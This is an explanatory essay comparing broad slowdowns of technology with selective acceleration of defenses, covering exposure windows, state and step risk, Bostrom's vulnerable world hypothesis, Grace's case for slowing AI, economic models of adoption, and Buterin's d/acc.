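# Slowing technology broadly or speeding up defenses selectively: arguments, history and costs

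## The question and the terms it needs

People who study science policy and existential risk ask whether technology should be slowed down for safety. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. New technology creates dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, but it also provides protections such as vaccines and software patches. Both often come from the same laboratories, and sometimes from the same experiment, so a policy meant to restrict the dangers tends to restrict the protections too.

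Suppose a funder finds a way to make all of biology 10 percent faster. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) lists ordinary ways to speed up science, such as testing better procedures at the agencies that fund research, training program managers, and systematically replicating important new results. After ten years, biology would be where it would otherwise have been after eleven. Vaccines would arrive up to a year early, and so would any knowledge that would let a small group design a virus deadlier than any in nature. Clancy, an economist, used to assume that faster science does good, but said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on large global problems, that cases like this were the reason to doubt it.

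Whether the funder has done good depends partly on dates. Say that designing such a virus becomes practical in year 10 and that an adequate defense reaches the public in year 15. The time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the deployment of an adequate defense is the exposure window, here five years. With these invented dates, a change of pace has the following effects:

| What changes pace | Capability arrives | Defense in place | Exposure window |
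|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | year 10 | year 15 | 5 years |
| All biology 10% faster, defense included | year 9.1 | year 13.6 | 4.5 years |
| Biology 10% faster, defense from another field | year 9.1 | year 15 | 5.9 years |
| All biology 10% slower, defense included | year 11.1 | year 16.7 | 5.6 years |
| Only the defensive work 10% faster | year 10 | year 13.6 | 3.6 years |
| Only the dangerous work 10% slower | year 11.1 | year 15 | 3.9 years |

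If everything speeds up together, the window opens sooner and is shorter, and if everything slows down together, the reverse happens. Clancy worries most about the case in the third row. Progress in AI, which happens largely outside the universities, might one day supply the defense, and a funder who speeds up only biology would then have brought the attack forward without bringing the defense forward too. The last two rows look good because they assume that somebody can tell the dangerous work from the defensive work and change the pace of one alone.

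### What "slowing" can mean

People who argue about slowing technology often have different proposals in mind, and these differ first in scope. The widest covers all of science. The environmentalist Bill McKibben took roughly this position in his book *Enough*. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he holds that people already have enough technology and that further progress should end. In a 2000 *Wired* article, Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, asked only that researchers give up certain fields, such as nanotechnology. Still narrower proposals restrict a single capability. For example, a 1995 protocol to the United Nations convention on conventional weapons bans laser weapons designed to blind people but not the lasers used in surgery and surveying. Sandberg surveys this and many other restrictions in *Differential Technology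 Development*.

They also differ in the means they use. Relinquishment means permanently giving up a technology, or the research that leads to it, as the parties to the blinding-laser protocol did. A moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined kind of research or deployment; the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for one on AI development in 2023. A speed limit, usually called pacing in the AI debate of 2026, lets the work continue but limits how fast it proceeds. Legislators rarely set such a limit directly, but cutting public funding can have a similar effect. In 1996, the United States Congress barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but Sandberg recounts that private funders and several states kept the field going.

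Any instrument can be combined with any scope, and an objection that defeats one combination may not apply to another. The Kurzweil Library's statement faults McKibben for ignoring the suffering that further progress could relieve. That is a serious reply to a permanent stop to all science, but it is irrelevant to a ban on blinding lasers. The argument from inevitability also applies to some proposals and not others. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered Joy that self-replicating technologies will come whatever anyone decides, and urged ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. Sandberg discusses a general form of this idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology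 could give them. If the conjecture is true, relinquishment eventually fails, but someone who asks for a five-year moratorium already accepts that the technology will arrive and disputes only the date. The weakness of a moratorium, which a lasting ban does not share, is that the work may resume after five years with nothing changed.

### Defensive, substitute and dual-use technology

A defensive technology lowers the harm that another technology can do. Vaccines and software patches are the standard examples. Sandberg treats safety technologies as a separate class because they modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. Both are defensive in the wide sense, but they differ in when people can develop them. A broad-spectrum vaccine can be ready before anyone builds the virus, but engineers generally can't fit a filter to a power station until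 the station exists.

A substitute technology gives the same benefit as a dangerous one with less danger. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, use low-emission energy as their model case and suggest that funders could treat synthetic biology and AI in a similar way. Substitutes appeal to people who want the benefit and tolerate the harm, such as a household that puts up with smoke to get electricity. They don't appeal to someone who wants a weapon because it kills.

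Much research is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for benefit or for harm. A method for predicting which mutations let a virus escape immunity is useful both to a vaccine designer and to somebody who wants to defeat the vaccine. The mathematician John von Neumann thought nearly all science was like this. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he wrote that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and guessed that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. Clancy comments that a delay of that length could be worth a good deal if a defense is on its way.

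The definition of the exposure window mentions deployment because an invention doesn't close the window until it is used. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long ocean voyages and argues that this order, which nothing about the technologies ruled out, would have prevented the great epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas. The point about order is a good one, but early invention alone would not have been enough to prevent the epidemics. Somebody would also have had to carry the vaccine across the Atlantic and give it to people whom the newcomers were often conquering.

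Opportunity cost is the benefit forgone when a technology arrives later or never. If a vaccine would save 100,000 lives a year, a two-year delay leads to 200,000 deaths it would have prevented, and a permanent ban leads to 100,000 a year until something else prevents them. Delaying a defensive technology also lengthens an exposure window.

### State risk and step risk

Delay does not affect all risks in the same way. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk.

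State risk builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Nuclear war and asteroid impacts are examples. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, it comes to about 1 percent over ten years, 2 percent over twenty and 63 percent over a thousand. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put this formally. They write δ for the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, and the probability of surviving to time *t* is then

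S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

If δ stays at any constant level above zero, S falls toward zero over time. A civilization that stagnates after acquiring some dangerous technology keeps its present hazard rate indefinitely. Many earlier models of the tradeoff between growth and risk treat stagnation as perfectly safe. A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), disputes this assumption.

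Step risk, also called transition risk, is the risk that comes from making an advance, however long the advance takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate it with Russian roulette, an image they borrow from the economist Charles Jones. With one bullet in six chambers, pulling the trigger carries a one-in-six chance of death, whether today or next year.

State risk and step risk can be combined in one calculation. Suppose humanity faces a transition with a step risk of 10 percent, and a state risk of 0.1 percent a year that a successful transition would end. Going ahead at once carries a total risk of 10 percent. Waiting ten years without making the step safer raises the total to 10.9 percent, because it adds ten years of state risk. Waiting lowers the total risk only if somebody uses the decade to make the step safer, in this example by bringing the step risk below about 9.1 percent. If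 that work brings the step risk down to 7 percent, the total falls to 7.9 percent.

McAleese makes this kind of comparison for superintelligent AI, which would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the step risk by about one percentage point, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, so if they were the only other danger, the benefit of a delay would far outweigh the added risk. War and other new technologies add far more, though how much more is disputed.

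The claim that pace leaves step risk unchanged holds if each risky experiment is equally dangerous no matter how many others are under way. But if haste causes accidents, because laboratories crowd their trials together or skip checks, then going slower lowers step risk directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore treat the effect of pace on step risk as ambiguous.

The second is that slowing raises total state risk but can lower the risk over the first few decades. Suppose the world spends twenty years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then twenty years at 0.5 percent while engineered viruses are within reach and defenses are poor, and after that is safe. The total risk is about 11 percent. At half the pace, the first forty years carry a risk of only about 4 percent because the bad stage has not yet begun, so the slowdown looks like a success to anyone who looks no further. But the bad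 stage then lasts forty years instead of twenty, and the total risk rises to about 21 percent. This example assumes that the world eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the hazard rate never falls toward zero, catastrophe eventually comes whatever the pace.

Many of the disputed dangers combine state risk and step risk. Clancy models engineered pandemics mainly as a state risk, with the yearly danger jumping once the means become available, so people worried about pandemics will ask how long the exposure lasts. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, which will lead people worried about it to ask how well prepared anyone is when it happens.

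### The Collingridge dilemma

Preparation requires some idea of what to prepare for. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, control is feasible, but people do not know the harms well enough to regulate it sensibly, because many effects appear only once the technology is in wide use. By the time the harms are plain, people have lost much of that control because industries and users have grown up around the technology and resist change.

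Controlling technology has not proved as hopeless as this would imply if taken strictly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but often manageable. One reason is that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A new factory process still emits pollutants that regulators know how to measure and limit. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyze in advance, but they are run by a fairly small number of competent organizations that can build in several layers of protection. People have even acted before any harm occurred. The Red Cross welcomed the blinding-laser protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle, though the purpose of that weapon was obvious.

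The same article lists the kinds of technology that have gone worse: those that do harm through newly discovered mechanisms, those whose dangers depend on how people and governments respond to them, and those that consist of broad, loosely defined capabilities. Synthetic biology and general-purpose AI arguably resemble these more than they resemble a factory. The successes also offer limited reassurance about existential risks. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, which worked because the air recovered, but regulators who act too late on an existential risk may not get a second chance.

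The debate has three positions. Supporters of a broad slowdown would slow all of science, or a whole field, without separating dangerous work from protective work. Supporters of selective acceleration would speed up protective technologies, with or without slowing the dangerous ones. A third camp would speed up everything. They disagree about whether anyone can identify defenses in advance, whether past attempts at restraint have held, what people lose by delaying, and whether anybody uses the extra time.

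## The case for slowing broadly

The best-known case for giving up whole areas of research came from inside the computer industry. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, worried about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. He thought the only realistic response was to hold back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not say exactly where the limits should fall. Within genetics, he chiefly feared a manufactured plague, but he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing.

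Joy thought these fields differed from nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves. An engineered organism could keep multiplying after its release, so a small accident could grow, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also worried that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Building the first nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that few people could get. Governments had also developed those weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit.

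Joy had little faith in defenses. One of his examples was the Reagan administration's plan to shield the United States from Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defenses might, at vast expense, let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. His other example came from Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology and proposed a shield of tiny machines to protect the biosphere from dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He then extended his conclusion to genetics and robotics without arguing separately for either.

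That extension is the weakest part of his case. A missile shield that lets through a few percent of the warheads has failed, but a vaccine that protects most people can end an epidemic, because the virus runs out of people to infect. Joy also thought the breakthrough to self-replicating molecular machines was quite likely within twenty years, but it didn't happen in that time. His point about replication still applies to viruses, which already copy themselves.

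Joy conceded that relinquishment would be hard to enforce. Nuclear tests leave radioactivity that inspectors can measure, but a commercial biology laboratory looks much the same whatever it makes. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, even though they would intrude on privacy and threaten trade secrets, and an ethical code under which scientists would report violations. But he feared these technologies because small groups could use them without rare materials, which also makes cheating easy. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, agreed that self-replication was a serious challenge but thought Joy had left out how society moderates a technology's development. Their reply makes his forecast less alarming, but it also makes restraint look more feasible, since a society that shapes its technologies can presumably hold some of them back.

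### The urn of inventions

Joy named the fields he feared, but in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what follows if the next danger could come from any field. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

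Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 percent in world output lasting more than a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

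He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain both the means of mass destruction and a strong incentive to use them | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
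| 2b | A great many people each do slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C |
| 0 | A hidden risk causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

Hidden risks are the strongest argument for caution about all technology. In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

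If people cannot see a ball's color before they draw it, they cannot choose the safe ones, and the only way to lower the risk in a given year is to draw fewer. Bostrom grants that trying to draw protective technologies first makes little sense in this simple version of the urn. But the danger is a step risk, so going slower only postpones it unless people use the time to prepare. Suppose one invention in a thousand is a black ball. At ten inventions a year, the chance of drawing a black ball within a century is about 63 percent, and at five a year it is about 39 percent. The slower civilization reaches 63 percent a century later, after the same thousand inventions. Bostrom notes that many people would still prefer a later catastrophe to an earlier one.

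He calls general relinquishment of technology a "non-starter". He counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so a complete stop would require nearly everyone in the world to give up inventing. If it succeeded, it would cause permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe in its own right.

Bostrom also thinks the simple urn is unrealistic, because inventors often get clues about whether a technology will be dangerous. He adds texture to the balls, so that someone reaching into the urn can feel a hint of a ball's color before drawing it. For example, using lasers to enrich uranium might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper, but it would plainly make bombs easier to build, so he advises researchers not to work on it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the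 dangerous ones lie.

Bostrom looks to global governance and far more effective policing than any today to handle dangers that give no advance sign. In one scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, which would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output. He does not say whether the protection would justify the risk of tyranny. Someone who accepts the hypothesis but rejects the tags has a reason to reconsider slowing technology down.

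### How much anyone wants to slow

Almost nobody defends slowing all of science. McKibben comes closest among the writers discussed so far, though that description of his view comes from an opponent. Joy proposed limits only on particular kinds of knowledge, although he also wrote that people should find outlets for their creativity "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth".

Post-growth writers and the philosopher Hans Jonas argue for limits other than a general slowdown of technology, though their work might seem to support one. Post-growth writers such as the anthropologist Jason Hickel mainly oppose growth in production and in the use of energy and materials. They do not generally oppose growth in knowledge, and many want cleaner technology sooner. Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that where humanity's survival is at stake, forecasts of disaster should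 count for more than forecasts of benefit, because nobody is entitled to gamble with humanity's existence. This rule is demanding for any technology that might end in catastrophe, but it gives no reason to slow research that carries no such risk.

Most advocates, then, want to slow a field or a technology. Slowing a whole field still counts as a broad slowdown.

### Whether restraint is possible

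Most advocates of slowing technology now have AI in mind. Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it with hardly any thought. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI was a good idea, and she spent most of the essay answering arguments that it can't be done.

She disputes the claim that valuable technologies are inevitable by listing several that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Many countries have chosen not to pursue cloning without any explicit agreement to do so. She also thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone,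 yet nobody seriously tried to develop the mold into a drug until 1939.

These examples are good evidence that delay is possible, but several of them, including penicillin and a vaccine against strep A, are delayed technologies that protect people. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

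A different worry is that if one country slows down, a less careful rival will win. Grace answers with a simple game. Building costs a player one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose ten units in a catastrophe. One player's expected payoffs are:

| | The other builds | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
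| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

In Grace's example, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if both expect it. Her payoffs imply that building is always the better choice when the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent, and abstaining is always better above 90 percent. If the catastrophe means losing 100 units instead of 10, mutual restraint becomes stable at about 8 percent instead of 45. Even then, a player who is sure that the other will build should build too, unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 90 percent. Rivals in this game therefore have a strong reason to talk to each other, but neither has a reason to stop alone. Grace warns that her numbers are invented and uses them only to show that a race is not inevitable.

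One of Grace's arguments specifically favors broad measures. Critics say that regulators understand too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. Grace replies that clumsy rules still slow a field down, often by accident, whereas someone who wants to speed up one specific thing may need to understand it. If she is right, a broad slowdown avoids the problem of separating harmful science from useful science, which von Neumann thought insoluble. But the same clumsy rules will also obstruct safety research.

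### Learning before committing

The case so far rests on the risk of catastrophe. Two groups of economists have argued for moving gradually for the more ordinary reason that people learn about a technology's harms over time.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many sectors can adopt a new technology that promises faster growth but carries an unknown risk of misuse. Society learns about the risk over time. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. They also find that if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a more productive technology also does more damage if it turns out badly, which makes it more important to learn about the risk before relying on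 it.

Firms that do not bear all the damage from a technology will not adopt it at the right pace on their own. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying one rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their tentative remedy as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors. This argument supports slowing deployment, and research could continue.

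In their model, people learn by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people can also learn by using the technology. The technology is either good or bad for society, and at each date a firm chooses the technology's scale, which can rise but never fall. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm.

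The regulator first works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. With μₜ for the current belief that the technology is good, ℓₜ for its scale, V for society's expected payoff and β for the discount applied to later periods, that path maximizes

E[Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ)], subject to ℓₜ ≥ ℓₜ₋₁.

The regulator then sets this path as a ceiling, adjusts it as evidence comes in, and lets the firm go as slowly as it likes below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result for society, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favors risk. If the technology has finitely many possible levels, the adaptive limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

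An invented example shows why a regulator needs only a ceiling on how fast a firm expands. Suppose that when the firm expands, society gains 10 if the technology is good and loses 20 if it is bad, while the firm gains 10 or loses only 5. Society should want expansion only if the chance that the technology is good exceeds two thirds, but the firm will expand if that chance exceeds one third. If the firm holds back, it must think the chance is no more than one third, so society would want it to hold back too.

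These results support slowing less strongly than the titles suggest. The theorem concerns the form of the rule, and the best ceiling could be so high that it has little effect. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. Gans (2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because harms come to light sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adoption can later be reversed. Much therefore depends on whether mistakes are reversible, as they often are with an office program but not with an escaped virus.

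### Defenses slow down, but institutions may not

The main objection to slowing a whole field is that it also delays the field's defenses, such as vaccines. McAleese argues similarly that delaying AI would postpone any help a safe superintelligence could give against other dangers.

Advocates reply that much of people's protection comes from laws, treaties, competent agencies and public understanding, which take years to develop and depend only partly on the pace of research. If a treaty takes twenty years to negotiate whatever scientists do, each year of delay in developing the weapon means one year less in which it exists without the treaty. This is the institutional-lag argument. Bostrom explains that the lag is long because somebody has to show why an agreement is needed, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up the machinery, and a few holdouts can add decades. Grace adds that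 even one extra year gives rivals a chance to reach better terms, and that public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020 as the coronavirus spread. Pope Leo XIV, in a 2026 encyclical that Koh and Sanguanmoo quote, calls for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". The 2026 proposals for pacing AI also rely partly on the hope that politics can catch up if given more time.

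Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cover this kind of preparation. A bad technology can become a good one as people develop laws, safety methods or vaccines, and waiting gives them time to do so. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that scaling up the technology never makes its harms easier to fix. That assumption fails if researchers need advanced AI systems to learn how to make AI safe or to design vaccines faster, in which case slowing AI would also delay the remedies.

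The institutional-lag argument also assumes that people start preparing before the danger is obvious. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging case. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. More time might not have saved the plan. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Joy quotes, thought Stalin's government would almost certainly have rejected any such proposal. Everyone understood the danger in the decades that followed, but, as Bostrom points out, the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament.

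Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and he gives treaties part of the credit for limiting their spread. But countries had time to negotiate those treaties because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to produce. An engineered virus might not require any material that scarce, in which case a comparable delay would have to come from deliberate restraint.

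## The case for speeding up defenses selectively

It is hard to enforce a ban on a weapon that anyone can build without scarce materials. Bostrom began with this problem in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he argued that people probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that some would violate any ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a few violations do little damage, but a single release of a self-replicating machine could be fatal. Governments and funders could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which later writers often call differential technology development. It means slowing the "implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up that of beneficial ones, especially those that make other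 technologies less hazardous.

### From Bostrom's paper to *Superintelligence*

The idea is much older than the name. In China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Sandberg suggests this may be the earliest attempt to advance some technologies to limit the harm from others.

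Bostrom's original case for speeding up defenses also called for slowing dangerous technologies. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible. In nanotechnology, if dangerous replicators turned out to be easier to build than a defense against them, he wanted states to restrict the machines that could make them until a defense was in place. As a last resort, he supported using force against a country that refused to cooperate.

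In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that Bostrom was still too dismissive of ordinary, imperfect bans. Nielsen compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are well worth having.

Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to hurry also included superintelligence and surveillance. He argued that a superintelligence would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the exposure window, which he called the "period of vulnerability", between the arrival of dangerous replicators and the deployment of defenses. Nielsen replies that a superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would include superintelligence on such a list, and wonders whether the lists simply reflect the worries of the day. In 2002, many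 people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) extends the idea beyond technology. It recommends advancing philosophy and social institutions too, because powerful tools might otherwise arrive before society has worked out how to use them well.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned the proposal into a general principle. As quoted in a seminar outline, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the principle is that decision-makers should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". In 2002, Bostrom had written of slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, and "development"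 extends the principle back to research. Because the principle covers natural risks, it gives a telescope that tracks asteroids the same priority as a vaccine against an engineered virus. *Differential technological development*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the book's reason for considering timing, which is that a technology's impact depends partly on when, by whom and in what context people develop it, and that funders can change those circumstances.

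### The exposure window in numbers

An invented example shows why the order of arrival matters as well as the pace. Suppose a danger arrives in year 10 and an adequate defense in year 14, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in each year between them. The chance of a catastrophe during an exposure window of *w* years is then 1 − 0.99ʷ, which comes to about 3.9 percent for four years. Five policies, all of which begin well before year 10, have these results:

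| Policy | Danger arrives | Defense arrives | Exposure window | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | year 10 | year 14 | 4 years | 3.9% |
| Pause everything for two years | year 12 | year 16 | 4 years | 3.9% |
| Halve all speeds | year 20 | year 28 | 8 years | 7.7% |
| Bring the defense forward three years | year 10 | year 11 | 1 year | 1% |
| Delay the danger alone by four years | year 14 | year 14 | none | 0% |

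Pausing everything for two years postpones the window between the danger and the defense without shrinking it, and halving all speeds doubles its length. Bringing the defense forward or delaying the danger makes people safer, and a year of either helps equally, so doing both by two years would also close the window. This arithmetic supports treating dangerous and defensive work differently, but not preferring acceleration to restraint. That preference has to rest on a belief that acceleration is easier to achieve or costs less.

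The example leaves out a lot, most importantly how people might use the extra time. If governments spent the two-year pause negotiating controls that halved the yearly risk, the total would fall to about 2 percent. If all speeds were halved instead, the same improvement would only keep the total at 3.9 percent, because the 0.5 percent yearly risk would last eight years. Supporters of a broad slowdown are betting on improvements of this kind.

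The example also assumes that work on the defense does not help the attacker. If the research brings both the defense and the danger forward by three years, the window is still four years long. Some defenders can't do much until they have seen the danger, so delaying the danger also delays their defense. The table also treats the defense as complete from the day it arrives, and leaves out other risks and the benefits that people lose by waiting.

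### A framework for funders

In a 2022 working paper, Sandberg, Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett and Allan Dafoe turned the principle into something a funding agency might use. They paired technologies that increase a risk with technologies that lower it. A funder would look for such pairs across a whole portfolio, then try to speed up the protective technology, delay the risky one, or both.

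The protective technology can be a safety technology, a defensive technology or a substitute. In his own chapter, Sandberg gives examples of each. The locks against unauthorized use that American engineers began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s are a safety technology. Seat belts and airbags are defensive, since they protect people in a crash without changing how a car basically works. Researchers have proposed vaccines for wild animals that spread from animal to animal on a live virus, and a delivery method without a virus could be a safer substitute.

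The nuclear locks also show how a good invention can fail in use. According to Sandberg, the military resented them, was slow to install them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

In the model case of low-emission energy, governments and companies supported solar power while it was still too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module falls by about 20 percent each time cumulative shipments double. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by nearly 90 percent, so early subsidies bring forward the date when buyers choose solar power for its price alone. According to the 2022 paper, the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. That is plausible for the climate, where every ton of carbon avoided helps a little, but less reassuring for an engineered virus, because a single release might do most of the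 damage.

The approach requires the ability to foresee what a technology will do and the ability to change when it arrives. Sandberg argues that foresight is easiest when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. For example, nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could tell long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be more destructive than a conventional one. Gradual improvement and slow adoption also help, because people can observe the early effects. General-purpose technologies are much harder to judge. Funders can make the most difference to timing in a neglected field that already has a working technical core, and the example of solar power suggests that sustained support can speed a technology up. Sandbrink et al. conclude only that both abilities are "sometimes viable".

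Sandberg and his colleagues also became more modest about the idea. In 2022, they called it a "principle" of responsible innovation. In their 2023 revision of the paper, they called it a "consideration", to be used alongside others and not as a substitute for broader governance.

The framework is also easier for funders to apply than Bostrom's principle, which requires people to decide whether a technology is dangerous or beneficial on the whole. A funder who follows Sandbrink et al. has to decide only whether one technology lowers a specific risk from another. People can agree that seat belts save lives, for example, without settling whether cars were a good idea.

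Even the easier task can be hard. Nielsen points out that a missile shield protects a country from attack but might also tempt it to strike first. Bostrom warns against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Nielsen has found that well-informed people often think it is obvious how to classify such a technology, but disagree about the answer.

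### Buterin's d/acc

The idea reached a much larger audience through Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. Fortune (2023) described his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted to build technology with far fewer reservations. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained his view with a picture of a boy who has a bear behind him and a fork in the road ahead. If the boy stands still, the bear catches him, but only one of the two roads leads somewhere good. Buterin thinks that pessimists overlook the danger of standing still, while enthusiasts for all technology overlook the need to choose the right road.

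He called his program d/acc, for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential acceleration. It covers four main kinds of defense. Physical defense includes power and supply systems that keep working in a crisis, and biological defense includes vaccines and clean indoor air. Cyber defense protects computers from intruders. Information defense helps people recognize falsehoods and scams, even when they disagree about who is trying to deceive them.

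In *d/acc*, a follow-up to the first essay, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show how several defenses could work together. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. Pocket air testers can detect the virus within a day of its being sequenced, and instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

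Several measures can together shrink an epidemic even if none is very effective alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtered air halves that number, and masks and staying home cut the remainder by 40 percent, each case leads to an average of 0.9 new ones, so the epidemic shrinks.

The case for speeding up defenses is also political, since the approach doesn't involve ordering anyone to do anything. Buterin thinks free and democratic societies do best when defense is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a period of conflict followed by rule by the strongest or by whoever offers protection. He also thinks central authorities can themselves be dangerous. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

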